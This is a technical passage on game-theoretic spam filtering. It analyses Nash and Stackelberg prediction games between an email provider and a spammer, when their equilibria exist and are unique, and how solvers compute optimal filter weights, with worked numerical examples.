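If the provider plays the first equilibrium and the spammer plays the second, the spam scores −0.66 and gets through. The edits aren't worth their cost to the spammer, because they cost him 5.83 and lower his score by only 1.66 compared with the first equilibrium. If the provider plays the second and the spammer plays the first, the filter blocks the spam by a huge margin, with a much larger weight than the provider needed. Both players would prefer the first equilibrium, where the weight and the editing cost are smaller. But the definition of an equilibrium gives neither player a reason to expect the other to choose that one.

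A stronger regulariser removes the second equilibrium. The filter in this example accepts no training errors. Suppose instead that it minimises the sum of the two hinge losses plus (r/2)w², so that it gives up some margin when the weight gets too large. The equilibrium at 6.83 then survives only if r is at most about 0.043, while the one at 1.172 survives until r reaches about 1.46. Between those values, 1.172 is the only equilibrium weight. (Below 0.043 there is also a third, at 8/(1 + 4r).)

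### When is there at least one?

At an editing price below 2, the filter that accepts no errors has no equilibrium at all. Brückner and colleagues prove that at least one exists if the game meets three requirements:

- Both loss functions are convex and have a continuous second derivative.
- Both penalties curve upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere, as a squared distance does.
- Each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set, meaning that any point between two permitted moves is also permitted.

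Under these requirements, each player has exactly one best response to any move by the other, and a slight change in that move changes the response only slightly. Replacing each player's move with the best response to the other's is therefore a continuous map from the set of all pairs of moves into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map leaves at least one pair unchanged, and that pair is an equilibrium.

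The strict filter falls outside the lemma because it has no permitted weight once the two messages coincide. With ρ = 1 and r = 0.25, again using total losses, a filter that tolerates errors has an equilibrium weight of 1.6, with the spam at 0.4. When these same players took turns, the weight cycled through 1, 2 and 0, so cycling doesn't prove that no equilibrium exists. Any intercept from −1 to 0.36 gives the same total loss, and a penalty on the intercept would break the tie.

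Features that can only be 0 or 1 violate the third requirement, so the model has to let the spammer change a fraction of a word. Brückner and colleagues expect this to make the filter more defensive than it should be, but still less defensive than a worst-case filter.

### When is there at most one?

Their uniqueness theorem builds on a 1965 result by J. Ben Rosen. Suppose a game had two equilibria, and draw a straight line from one to the other. At each point on the line, multiply the slope of the filter's cost in w by the line's step in w, multiply the slope of the sender's cost in x' by the line's step in x', and add the two products.

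At the first equilibrium, this sum can't be negative, because then one of the players could lower his cost by moving along the line. At the second it can't be positive, because then one of them could lower his cost by moving back. So if the sum always rises along any line, there can't be two equilibria.

How fast the sum rises depends on how each player's slope changes when either player moves. The pseudo-Jacobian is the matrix of these changes, called "pseudo" because its rows come from two different cost functions. If the pseudo-Jacobian J is positive definite, meaning that d·Jd > 0 for every nonzero vector d, the sum is guaranteed to rise.

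With one spam message and one feature, we can write the condition out. Let u be the step in w and v the step in x'. Let f and g be the slopes of the filter's and the sender's loss at the current score, and suppose that the two losses have the same curvature k there. The sum rises at the rate

k(x'u + wv)² + ru² + (f + g)uv + ρv²

The first term is never negative, because convex losses have a curvature of zero or more. The other three have a positive sum if (f + g)² is less than 4rρ and u and v are not both zero. The full proof splits the pseudo-Jacobian for n messages in the same way, into a part from the curvature of the losses, a part that compares the slopes with the penalties, and a remainder that can't be negative. The proof needs three conditions.

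The proof requires the two losses to have equal curvature, which Brückner and colleagues call a crucial restriction. If the curvatures differed, the terms in k would no longer form a square, and with large weights they could outweigh all the other terms. The logistic losses meet the requirement because log(1 + e^z) and log(1 + e^−z) differ by z, which is linear and so has no curvature. The players may still disagree about how important each message is, because the proof rescales the sender's slope for each message by cᵢ/dᵢ.

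**Enough regularisation.** When both players use the logistic loss, the condition is

rρ ≥ n(c₁d₁ + … + cₙdₙ)

With equal factors, the right-hand side is 1. A provider that expects an editing price of 8 then needs r to be at least 0.125, and one that expects a lower price has to regularise more. Brückner and colleagues find this intuitive, since old mail is a poor guide when the spammer can change his messages a lot, so the filter should not fit it closely. The penalty can be heavy, though, because with 400 training messages, r = 0.125 is as strong as r = 50 in a formula that sums the losses.

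Importance factors can raise or lower this bound, because players who care about different messages have less influence on each other. If both players put half of their total importance on the same message out of 400, the product rρ has to be at least 100. A product of 0.36 is enough if half the mail is spam, the provider puts 90% of its importance on the legitimate half, and the sender puts 90% of his on the spam.

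The editing penalty must be separable, meaning that the penalty for editing one message doesn't depend on the edits to another, unless both players give each message the same importance. The squared distance is separable because it is a sum with one term per message. A reduced penalty for making the same edit in many messages would not work if the players gave messages different importance, because the factors cᵢ/dᵢ would scale the effects that two linked messages have on each other by different amounts.

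### A proof that failed

The theorem had a predecessor with much weaker conditions. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer claimed that there is exactly one equilibrium whenever the losses are convex and twice differentiable, the penalties are strictly convex, and one player's loss rises with the score while the other's falls. They set no lower limit on the penalties and did not require equal curvature.

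Christian Kanzow, the mathematician who joined them for the 2012 paper, found the mistake. The proof split the pseudo-Jacobian into two matrices and showed that all the eigenvalues of each had a positive real part. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it doesn't turn.) That would be enough to prove symmetric matrices positive definite, but a pseudo-Jacobian is generally not symmetric. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, but it is not positive definite, because d·Jd is −8 in the direction d = (1, −1). Adding the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1), whose eigenvalues are also both 1, gives a matrix with eigenvalues 12 and −8.

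The 2009 claim itself is also false, as a small game shows. There is one spam message at x = 2, with no legitimate mail and no intercept. Both players use the logistic loss, with r = 0.002 and ρ = 5. All the 2009 conditions hold, provided that we put some large bound on the moves, but three different pairs are equilibria:

| Filter's weight w | Altered spam x' | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4.24 | 1.16 | 4.91 |
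| 8.94 | 0.31 | 2.81 |
| 11.78 | 0.12 | 1.38 |

Readers can check each pair against the two best-response conditions, rw = x'/(1 + e^z) and ρ(2 − x') = w/(1 + e^−z), where z is the score. The product rρ is 0.01 here, a hundredth of what the 2012 theorem requires.

### Legitimate mail makes it harder

In the 2012 game, the sender may alter legitimate mail too, whereas Brückner and Scheffer held it fixed in their 2009 experiments. The theorem also covers the game with fixed legitimate mail. An equilibrium still exists, because a set with one permitted move is closed, bounded and convex. The pseudo-Jacobian of that game is a principal submatrix of the original, obtained by deleting the rows and columns for legitimate messages. If d·Jd is positive for every direction d, it is positive for the directions that leave legitimate mail unchanged, so the smaller matrix is also positive definite.

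Holding legitimate mail fixed relaxes the condition on the penalties. On spam, the filter's loss falls as the score rises while the sender's loss grows, so the slopes f and g partly cancel, and under the logistic loss their sum stays between −1 and 1. On legitimate mail, both players want a low score, so both slopes are positive and their sum can come close to 2. If only spam can move and all messages count equally, it is enough for the product rρ to equal a quarter of the share of spam. When half the mail is spam, that is 0.125 instead of 1.

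The mail on which the players agree is the greater threat to uniqueness, because there can be several ways to reach their shared goal. Suppose that there is a single legitimate message at x = 0, that its sender may edit it, and that r and ρ are both 0.4. In one equilibrium, the filter's weight is 0.64 and the sender moves his message to −0.64. In a second, both signs are reversed, and in a third, both values are zero. Each of the first two gives a score of −0.41, and the filter delivers the message. But if the filter follows one of these two equilibria and the sender follows the other, the score is +0.41 and the filter blocks the message, even though delivery is better for both players.

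Real correspondents don't usually set up such codes with a spam filter, which is a good reason to hold legitimate mail fixed. The model's sender hardly changed legitimate mail anyway, as in the experiments where the filter moved first. At equilibrium with logistic losses, the sender made 1.7 edits per legitimate message on a provider's mail, compared with 53.7 per spam message.

### Which losses qualify?

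The table applies the conditions to several pairs of losses, with equal importance for all messages and legitimate mail free to move.

| Losses | Twice differentiable? | Equal curvature? | Penalties that guarantee one equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic for both | Yes | Yes | rρ ≥ 1 |
| Trigonometric for both | Yes | Yes | rρ > 1 |
| Squared for both | Yes | Yes | rρ above roughly the square of the largest possible score |
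| Hinge for both | No | No | None |
| Logistic for the filter, linear for the sender | Yes | No | None |

"None" means only that the theorem gives no guarantee. The one-weight example pairs a hinge loss with a linear loss and still has a single equilibrium weight for a wide range of r.

The hinge loss fails the smoothness condition because its slope jumps. On a spam message, the filter's loss has a corner at a score of 1, and the sender's has one at −1. Rounding off the corners would make both losses smooth, but they would then curve at different scores and so fail the equal-curvature condition.

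The trigonometric loss of Brückner and colleagues avoids both problems. It starts from max(0, −z) for a spam message, which has its corner at zero, and replaces the corner with a piece of a cosine curve. With a smoothing width δ, the filter's loss on spam is

- −z if z is below −δ
- (δ − z)/2 − (δ/π)cos(πz/2δ) if z is between −δ and δ
- 0 if z is above δ

The sender's loss is the mirror image of the filter's. Both losses curve only between −δ and δ, and by the same amount at each score. The smoothing width also serves as the margin. A filter with all its weights at zero would have no loss without smoothing, but with smoothing it has a loss of about 0.18δ on every message, which it can reduce by scoring spam above δ and legitimate mail below −δ.

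Brückner and colleagues wanted a second loss that ignores messages the filter classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, as the hinge loss does but the logistic loss does not. They call the two resulting filters Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine.

The theorem does not cover a hostile spammer, who maximises the filter's logistic loss, because his own loss is not convex. For this case, Brückner and Scheffer solved the equivalent zero-sum game, which gives the equilibrium if there is exactly one.

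### Finding the equilibrium

The provider simulates both sides of the game on its old mail before it deploys the filter. If the two simulated players take turns, their moves can grow without limit even when there is a single equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues use two methods that prevent this.

In the first, the computer measures how far a pair of moves is from equilibrium by adding up what each player could save by switching to his best response. (It weights the sender's savings on each message by cᵢ/dᵢ.) This total is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. The method goes as follows:

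1. Start with any weights and the unaltered mail.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's current move.
3. Try moving both players all the way to these responses. If that doesn't reduce the total possible savings by enough, try a fifth of the way, then a twenty-fifth, and so on.
4. Make the move, and return to step 2 until the moves hardly change.

The shorter step works even on the toy objective with both penalties at 0.5, where taking turns made the weight grow without limit. At a starting weight of 1 and shift of 0, the possible savings are 1.25. A full step would raise them to 5, so the method rejects it. A fifth of a step leads to a weight of 0.8 and a shift of 0.4, with savings of 1. Each further round cuts the savings by 20%, and the weight and shift both approach the equilibrium at zero.

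Finding the best responses is itself a training problem, and step 3 has to solve it again for every step length it tries. The second method, extragradient descent, needs only slopes:

1. Let each player take a trial step downhill on his own cost.
2. Work out both slopes at the trial point.
3. Go back to the starting point and make the real step with the slopes from the trial point.
4. If a step leads outside the permitted moves, replace it with the nearest permitted pair. Repeat until the moves hardly change.

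Looking ahead matters because each player's downhill direction changes when the other moves. Suppose the toy objective has no penalties, the weight starts at 1 and the shift at 0, and each step is half the slope. Ordinary descent then leads to a weight of 1 and a shift of 0.5, which is further from the equilibrium at zero than the start. Looking ahead uses this only as a trial point and steps from the original start with the slopes found there. That leads to a weight of 0.75 and a shift of 0.5, which is closer to the equilibrium than the start.

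Both methods converge to the unique equilibrium when the conditions of the theorem hold. The first usually took only a few rounds on email but up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. The second often took several thousand rounds, each needing much less computation, and Brückner and colleagues could not say which was faster overall. To keep the problem small, they described each message by its relation to the training messages instead of by its words. With 400 training messages, each message has 400 features instead of one for each of the more than 540,000 different terms in the provider's mail.

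They also tested what happens when the penalties are too small. They repeatedly drew 400 messages and ran both methods from different random starting points. When rρ was at least 1, the two methods always ended at the same weights, up to rounding error. They still did so when the product fell short by a factor of up to 4. With larger shortfalls, some runs failed to converge or headed for different equilibria. (The text gives these shortfalls as factors of 8 and 16, but the key to the graph implies 16 and 64.)

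So the bound is sufficient but not necessary, and a provider can go somewhat below it. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between ten runs doesn't prove there is only one equilibrium, because a second one may be hard to find. A provider that goes below the bound could at least restart the computation several times and distrust the result if the weights differ.

### Should the filter be random?

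So far each player has chosen a single move. Spammers often randomise, for example by padding messages with words picked at random from a dictionary, and a provider could also pick its weights at random so that the spammer can't learn them exactly. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) extends the Nash prediction game to random moves. Each player chooses the parameters of a probability distribution, draws a move from it, and tries to minimise their expected cost. The paper's conditions for a unique equilibrium again require a positive definite pseudo-Jacobian, now for the expected costs.

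With convex costs, however, a player gains nothing within the game by randomising. Against any given mix of spam, the average cost of several sets of weights is at least as high as the cost of using their average. A provider free to choose any distribution could therefore always do as well with a single filter, so any lasting randomness comes from limits on the distributions it may choose. Randomising can help only with something outside the game, such as a spammer who departs from the model. Rota Bulò and colleagues expected their filter to cope better with such departures, and tested it against attacks it had not been designed for.

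Randomising does help when the provider must make all-or-nothing decisions. Dritsoula and colleagues let the defender block any set of possible messages, not just those a weighted sum of features could pick out, and each player's payoff depends on actual detections and false alarms instead of a smooth loss. In most cases their game has no equilibrium without randomness, because the attacker responds to a fixed filter by switching to messages that the filter lets through, and the defender then wants a different filter.

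Their model suits an attacker who profits before he is caught. In this example, a spammer rents an account and sends one of three kinds of mailing. He keeps his reward even if the provider closes the account, but he then loses 4. The provider loses whatever the spammer earns and gains 4 by closing his account. Half of all accounts belong to spammers, and the provider loses 8 by closing a legitimate one. The last two columns give the equilibrium.

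| Mailing | Spammer's reward | Share of legitimate senders who send similar mail | Probability that the spammer sends it | Probability that the provider closes the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Pushy | 2 | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| Blatant | 3 | 10% | 20% | 50% |

Each kind of mailing earns the spammer 1 on average, after accounting for the risk of losing his account, so he has no reason to prefer any of them. The provider does equally well whether or not it closes accounts that send pushy mailings, because its expected gain from spammers (60% of 4) equals its expected loss from legitimate senders (30% of 8). The same is true of blatant mailings. For mild mailings, the expected loss from false alarms would exceed the gain, so the provider leaves those accounts open.

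If the provider always closed accounts with pushy or blatant mailings, the spammer would send only mild ones. The provider would then catch nobody and still close legitimate accounts, so it would do better to stop closing accounts. Once it stopped, the spammer would go back to blatant mailings.

Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the structure of this example holds in general. The provider can get these probabilities by randomly choosing a threshold for the spammer's reward. It closes accounts with a reward of 2 or more 25% of the time, only those with a reward of 3 another 25% of the time, and none the other 50%. The probability of each threshold is the increase in reward at that threshold divided by the cost of detection. The spammer imitates legitimate senders wherever the provider is unsure, sending three pushy mailings for every blatant one, as they do.

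Thresholds are enough because only the probability of detection for each kind of message affects the payoffs. At equilibrium this probability never falls as the reward rises, and a mixture of thresholds can produce any such pattern. With 100 possible messages, the provider therefore has to consider at most 101 thresholds instead of 2^100 possible filters.

The provider should rank messages by what they would earn the spammer. A linear filter, which scores each message by a weighted sum of word features, can reproduce that ranking only if the reward follows such a sum. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that a classifier with a fixed form, such as logistic regression, is otherwise suboptimal however well the provider trains it. Their conclusion depends on their payoffs, including a penalty for detection that is the same for every message, and requires the provider to know the reward of every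 possible message. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, drop the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's objective, and still find that threshold classifiers with a small number of parameters can describe every equilibrium.

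## What weights are optimal when the spammer sees the filter first?

A filter that runs for weeks gives the spammer time to send himself test messages and learn its weights. A provider that expects this should judge each set of weights by the filter's loss after the spammer has adapted his messages to them. Brückner and Scheffer modelled this in 2011 as the Stackelberg prediction game, in which the filter moves first and the spammer follows. This game needs weaker assumptions than the simultaneous one. The spammer can see the weights, so he only has to minimise his own loss and doesn't have to work out an equilibrium. Even if there are several equilibria, the players can't aim for different ones.

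### A problem inside a problem

With the importance factors cᵢ and dᵢ from the simultaneous game, and h for the sender's loss, the two costs are

filter: F(w, x') = Σ cᵢ ℓ(w·x'ᵢ, yᵢ) + (r/2)||w||²

sender: G(w, x') = Σ dᵢ h(w·x'ᵢ) + (ρ/2n) Σ ||x'ᵢ − xᵢ||²

The provider wants the weights w that minimise F(w, x'), where x' is whatever minimises G(w, x') for those weights. If several replies minimise G, Brückner and Scheffer have the provider plan for the one that gives the highest F. This is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation problem is a constraint in another.

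Jeroslow showed in 1985 that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when all the objectives and constraints are linear, so no known method is fast in every case. Limits on the spammer's moves cause much of the difficulty. Suppose that a spam message has one feature, which can't fall below zero, and that without this limit the spammer would respond to the filter's weight w with x' = 1 − w/2. His response falls to zero as w rises to 2, then stays there, so the provider's objective has a kink at w = 2. With thousands of features, there may be many such kinks.

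The usual approach replaces the inner problem with the conditions that hold at its solution. When moves are limited, some of these conditions switch on and off, and solvers can handle those only approximately. Brückner and Scheffer note that such methods suit only small problems and may not reach even a local optimum, a point that no small change improves.

### One number per message

Brückner and Scheffer therefore look at a special case in which the sender may move each message anywhere in the feature space and his loss h is convex and smooth. He then has exactly one best reply, which runs along the weight vector:

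x'ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw

Here τᵢ is a single number, negative when he lowers the score. The altered score is w·xᵢ + τᵢ||w||². The best-response condition for each message becomes

τᵢ = −(n dᵢ/ρ) h'(w·xᵢ + τᵢ||w||²)

Putting this reply into the filter's cost removes the inner problem. What remains, and what their theorem states, is the following:

minimise over w and all τᵢ:  Σ cᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ + τᵢ||w||², yᵢ) + (r/2)||w||²

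subject to the condition on τᵢ for every message. The worst-case choice among several replies disappears, since there is only one reply. The problem is also much smaller. With 400 messages of 400 features each, the sender controls 160,000 numbers, and the theorem reduces them to 400.

The new problem is still not jointly convex in w and the τᵢ, so the theorem does not guarantee that a solver will find the best filter. Brückner and Scheffer show that sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly solves a quadratic approximation of the problem, can find a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. This requires the filter's loss to have two continuous derivatives and the sender's to have three.

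### Worst-case, linear and logistic senders

The theorem covers two of the three senders that Brückner and Scheffer study. It leaves out the hostile one, whose loss is not convex. For him they go back to the bilevel problem, which splits into a separate maximisation for each message. They then replace the editing penalty with a fixed distance that each message moves. If the filter uses the hinge loss, the result is an earlier method, the support vector machine for invariances. (A support vector machine is a linear filter trained with the hinge loss and a regulariser.)

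They call the penalty and the fixed distance equivalent, but this is only loosely true. With a logistic loss, a hostile spammer who is penalized for his edits makes most of them to spam that already gets through. To match the penalty, the provider would need a different distance for each message, and new distances whenever the weights changed.

With equal importance factors, the linear sender has the same τᵢ of −1/ρ for every message. Call the resulting fall in each score κ:

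κ = ||w||²/ρ

If the filter uses the hinge loss, it has zero loss on a spam message when the original score is at least 1 + κ, and on a legitimate message when the original score is at most −(1 − κ). These are the constraints of the support vector machine with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor proposed in 2003 for sorting documents. Brückner and Scheffer find the larger margin for spam intuitive, since spam varies more than legitimate mail. As the penalty for editing spam grows, κ shrinks to zero and the filter becomes an ordinary support vector machine.

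The smaller margin for legitimate mail can lead the filter to block it. With the weights of 2, 1.5 and −1.5 used earlier and a price of 4, κ is 2.13. A legitimate message could score as high as 1.13 without adding to the filter's loss, because the model assumes that its sender will edit it until it scores −1. A real correspondent won't do that, so the filter would block the message.

The uneven margins also depend on the model having no separate intercept. If every message moves and the provider can choose an intercept without penalty, the provider can cancel the senders' edits by raising the intercept by κ, and the best weights are those of an ordinary support vector machine. The larger margin changes the weights only if the regulariser covers the intercept or legitimate mail does not move.

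For the logistic sender, τᵢ solves

τᵢ(1 + e^−(w·xᵢ + τᵢ||w||²)) + n dᵢ/ρ = 0

The solver finds the weights and the τᵢ at the same time.

### What changes if only spam moves

If legitimate mail stays fixed, the game with a linear spammer becomes about as easy as ordinary training. Brückner and Scheffer don't state this result, but it follows from their formula. The score of an altered spam message is

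z' = w·x + b − ||w||²/ρ

The first two terms of z' are linear in the filter's weights and intercept, and the last is a convex function with a minus sign, so z' is concave. If we average two filters, the averaged filter gives altered spam at least the average of their two scores. For example, let x = 2, b = 0 and ρ = 2. Weights of 1 and 3 each give a score of 1.5, and the average weight, 2, gives a score of 2.

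With a non-increasing loss, such as the hinge or logistic loss, a higher score on spam can only help the filter. These losses are also convex, so the averaged filter's loss on spam is at most the average of the two filters' losses. The spammer doesn't alter legitimate mail, so the loss on it is convex as usual, and so is the regulariser. This makes the whole problem convex, so any local optimum is the best filter overall.

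The argument fails when legitimate senders also change their mail, because a higher score on legitimate mail is a disadvantage. One example has a single legitimate message at x = 0, no intercept, a logistic loss for the filter, a linear sender, and r = ρ = 0.4. The filter's objective reaches its minimum of 0.28 at weights of 0.99 and −0.99. At their average, which is zero, the objective is 0.69. With either weight, the filter relies on the sender to edit his message in the direction that lowers its score. In this example, the two separate optima disappear if rρ is at least 1, but the spam-only result doesn't need that condition.

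The guarantee of finding the best filter requires a linear spammer. For a logistic spammer with one message at x = 1 and a penalty of 1 for altering it, weights of 2, 4 and 6 give altered scores of 0, −0.84 and −1.36. The middle score is below the average of the other two, so the score is not concave in the weight. Once his message gets through, the spammer has less reason to alter it further, so each further increase in the weight lowers the score by less. The provider may still find a good filter, but it can't be sure that no better one exists.

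### The value of going first

A game with one spam message at x = 1, no legitimate mail and no intercept is small enough to solve by hand. The costs are

filter: ½(1 − wx')² + ¼w²

spammer: wx' + (x' − 1)²

In the usual notation, r is ½ and ρ is 2. The spammer's best reply is x' = 1 − w/2, which gives his message a score of w − w²/2. This score is at most ½ for any weight w. Because the squared loss is non-increasing for scores below 1, the filter's problem is still convex here.

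If both players move at once, the filter's best response to x' is w = x'/(x'² + ½). Combining this with the spammer's reply gives

w³ − 4w² + 8w − 4 = 0

whose only real solution is 0.704. If the filter commits first, it minimises

½(1 − w + w²/2)² + ¼w²

and setting the slope to zero gives w³ − 3w² + 5w − 2 = 0, with the solution 0.547. The table adds two further cases: a filter trained on the unaltered message, and a spammer who commits first.

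| Order of play | Weight w | Altered spam x' | Filter's cost | Spammer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter ignores the spammer, who then replies | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.265 | 0.556 |
| Both move at once | 0.704 | 0.648 | 0.272 | 0.580 |
| Filter commits first | 0.547 | 0.727 | 0.256 | 0.472 |
| Spammer commits first | 0.696 | 0.590 | 0.295 | 0.579 |

When the filter commits first, its cost is 6% lower than in simultaneous play and the spammer's is 19% lower. They couldn't both gain in a zero-sum game. The spam's score falls from 0.456 to 0.397, which hurts the filter, but the filter saves more than it loses by having a smaller regularisation term. The spammer gains from the lower score and from editing less.

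When the spammer has a single best reply, the filter never does worse by committing first, because it can commit to the weight it would choose in the simultaneous game and get the same result. The spammer has no such guarantee, but he benefits here because his cost rises with the weight, and the filter chooses a smaller weight when it commits first.

In the first two rows, a provider whose filter is visible does worse with the simultaneous-play weight of 0.704 than with 0.667, the weight chosen without accounting for the spammer. In simultaneous play, the filter responds to weakened spam by raising its weight, and a spammer who can see the higher weight edits more. Retraining on the altered spam has the same effect, raising the weight from 0.667 to 0.706 in the first round before it settles at 0.704.

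We can say more generally why commitment favours small weights. With a linear spammer and fixed legitimate mail, let P be the total pull of the spam on the filter, meaning the sum of the rates at which the filter's loss falls as each altered score rises. At the committed optimum, the weights satisfy the same equation as a best response to the altered spam, except that the regulariser is stronger:

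r becomes r + P/ρ

In the example, P is 0.603, so r rises from 0.5 to about 0.80. The increase is larger when edits are easy to make or when much of the spam scores low enough to affect the weights. Smaller weights also shrink κ, so a provider that adopted uneven margins but kept κ fixed would miss this effect unless it also raised r.

As in the payoff table, the provider has to keep its commitment. Once the spammer has sent his message at 0.727, the provider could switch to a weight of 0.707 and reduce its cost from 0.256 to 0.243. But if the spammer expects the switch, he won't hold back.

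### Exact answers for the squared loss

When both players use the squared loss, a provider can find the globally optimal filter even though senders may alter every message. *Optimal learning from verified training data* (Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding, 2020) sets up this version for people who want a particular prediction, such as a wine producer who wants a higher quality score. Each message or product has a true label yᵢ and a target tᵢ, the score its sender wants. In email, tᵢ would be −1 for every sender.

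Let a = ||w||²/ρ. The sender's best reply gives a score of

z'ᵢ = (w·xᵢ + a tᵢ)/(1 + a)

and the filter minimises the sum of (z'ᵢ − yᵢ)². As the weights grow, a grows faster than w·xᵢ, and the score moves towards the sender's target. The filter's cost is a ratio of two polynomials in the weights, which is not convex.

Bishop and his co-authors find the minimum loss by guessing a value q, checking whether any filter achieves a loss below q, and using the answer to halve the range of possible values. Each check is a non-convex problem, but the S-lemma turns it into a semidefinite program, which is a convex problem whose unknowns must make a certain matrix have no negative eigenvalues. The method is exact if the computer solves each program exactly, but the computer has to solve many of them, about 30 in tests by Wang and colleagues.

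Those tests, from 2021, accompanied a faster method. Wang and his co-authors made q one of the unknowns, so that a single semidefinite program gives the answer, and then simplified that program. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the guessing method took 7,496 seconds, the single program 178 seconds and the simplified version 0.37 seconds. They report a speed-up of more than 20,000 times, but this leaves out the 0.41 seconds taken by a matrix decomposition that the simplified version requires. Including it reduces the speed-up to about 9,700 times.

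The decomposition becomes the obstacle when there are many features. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoid it with a change of variables:

u = 2w/(√ρ(1 + a))  and  v = (a − 1)/(a + 1)

Then ||u||² + v² = 1, so every filter corresponds to a point on a sphere. Zero weights sit at one pole, and the opposite pole stands for infinitely large weights. In these variables the altered score is

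z'ᵢ = (√ρ/2)u·xᵢ + (1 + v)tᵢ/2

which is linear in u and v. The game has become an ordinary least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere.

For one spam message at x = 2 with a target of −1, a label of +1 and a price of 1, the sphere is a circle and the altered score is u − (1 + v)/2. The highest score on the circle is 0.618, at u = 0.894 and v = −0.447, which converts back to a weight of 0.618. Ordinary least squares would choose a weight of 0.5, which gives the original message a score of 1 but the altered one only 0.6. A weight of 2 would be much worse, because the spammer would lower the score to zero.

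A sphere is not a convex set, but researchers have studied this type of problem for decades and know how to find the global minimum. The 2022 method's running time grows in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the data. This suits word features, since an email contains only a tiny part of the vocabulary. In a simulation with 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, where one entry in a thousand was nonzero, the 2021 method took 1,082 seconds and the 2022 method took 0.24. With 5,000 examples, 10,000 features and every entry nonzero, they took 95 and 1.6 seconds.

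Wei and colleagues proposed another solver for the sphere problem in April 2026. It alternates between a least-squares step that ignores the sphere and a projection back onto it, with a correction term that brings the two into agreement. The least-squares step uses the same matrix each time, so the solver can do the most time-consuming part once. Wei and colleagues report accuracy similar to earlier solvers and shorter running times, particularly with many features and sparse data.

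The proof that the method finds the best point seems incomplete. It shows that the method approaches a point where the first-order conditions hold, then treats any such point as globally optimal. But on a sphere, the worst point also satisfies those conditions. The 2022 paper lists a further condition, on the curvature of the problem, that rules out the worst point. The new solver may well still reach the best point in practice.

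The model's fit to email is a bigger concern than its speed. The published tests involve predicting wine quality, house prices, medical costs and the number of comments on a blog. In NeurIPS's reviews of *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (2020), one reviewer found the model natural but narrow, and another doubted that the analysis would extend beyond linear regression. The model also assumes that legitimate mail is altered, which is a further problem for spam filtering. Holding legitimate mail fixed would break the change of variables, because the score of a fixed message is w·x, without the division by 1 + a that makes the altered scores linear on the sphere.

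### Following the slope

For other losses, the provider can improve its filter in small steps, as long as each step accounts for the spammer's reply. In the one-message example, the slope of the filter's objective at a weight of 0.704 is zero if we hold the spam fixed but 0.19 if we include the reply, so a smaller weight would be better.

Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, calculate this full slope when the reply has no formula. They simulate an attacker who improves his move over T small steps and then work out how his final move depends on the defender's choice. They offer two ways to do so:

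- The backward method stores every step of the simulation and goes through them in reverse. Its running time hardly depends on the number of features, but its memory use grows with T.
- The forward method updates the dependence during the simulation and stores only the current step. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of quantities the attacker controls.

The attacker controls many variables because he chooses a new version of every message. With 400 messages of 400 features each, the forward method would have to track 160,000 quantities, so the backward method is better if the computer has enough memory.

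The simulation must also run long enough. Suppose each simulated step in the one-message game moves the spammer half the remaining distance to his best reply, starting from the original message. A provider that simulates one step chooses a weight of 0.635, and one that simulates three steps chooses 0.571. The correct weight is 0.547. A provider that stops early underestimates the spammer's edits and so chooses weights that are too large.

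Naveiro and Ríos Insua assume the attacker always has a single best reply. Like Brückner and Scheffer's solver, their method can stop at a local optimum when the problem isn't convex.

### When the spammer has several best replies

The spammer may have several equally good replies, and his choice among them matters to the provider if they lead to different losses for it. The 2024 model of Benfield and colleagues allows for such ties and for a spammer whose optimization problem is not convex. The model is called pessimistic because the spammer picks the tied reply that is worst for the provider, whereas in an optimistic model he would pick the one that is best for it.

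The computer generates the spam by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each word of each message and including the word if the number exceeds a cutoff. The spammer chooses the cutoff for each word, which determines how often the word appears. A smooth curve replaces the jump at the cutoff so that standard methods can calculate slopes, and the spammer also controls how steep this curve is.

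Benfield and his co-authors prove that a spammer who generates one message has several best replies if he has any. Their proof reverses the direction of the curve and moves the cutoff, which leaves the message unchanged. These ties are harmless because the filter's loss is the same for identical messages, so the proof doesn't show that pessimism changes the answer.

The model also has no penalty for editing, because the spammer's objective is only the sum of his losses on the generated messages. So if he generates only spam and has a logistic loss, he has no exact best reply to any filter with nonzero weights. He can always lower his loss a little further by making an incriminating word rarer or an innocent one more common.

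The model is solved by looking for a point that satisfies three sets of equations. The first requires that the filter can't improve by a small change in its weights while the spam stays fixed. The second relates the filter's loss to the spammer's. The third requires that the spammer can't improve by a small change either. There are more equations than unknowns, so the search uses the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which reduces the total squared error of all the equations.

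The first set of equations leaves out the effect of the weights on the spammer's reply, which is the reason to go first. In the one-message game, the committed pair of 0.547 and 0.727 doesn't satisfy this set, because the filter's slope with the spam held fixed is −0.16. The theorem behind the equations avoids the contradiction by assuming that the spammer's loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from his best replies. A smooth loss is flat at its minimum and at first rises only with the square of the distance, so the assumption fails in that game and in most others like it. Benfield and colleagues note that their conditions resemble those for a Nash equilibrium. They report better predictions on later spam and fake reviews than Brückner and Scheffer's model gives, but this may not be because their method finds better Stackelberg weights.

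### Applicants instead of spammers

Strategic classification, which Moritz Hardt and co-authors named in 2016, has the same order of play. A bank publishes its lending rule, or a school publishes its admission criteria, and applicants then respond. Benfield and colleagues list the Hardt model as zero-sum, but that label doesn't fit well, because a creditworthy applicant and the bank both want the loan approved.

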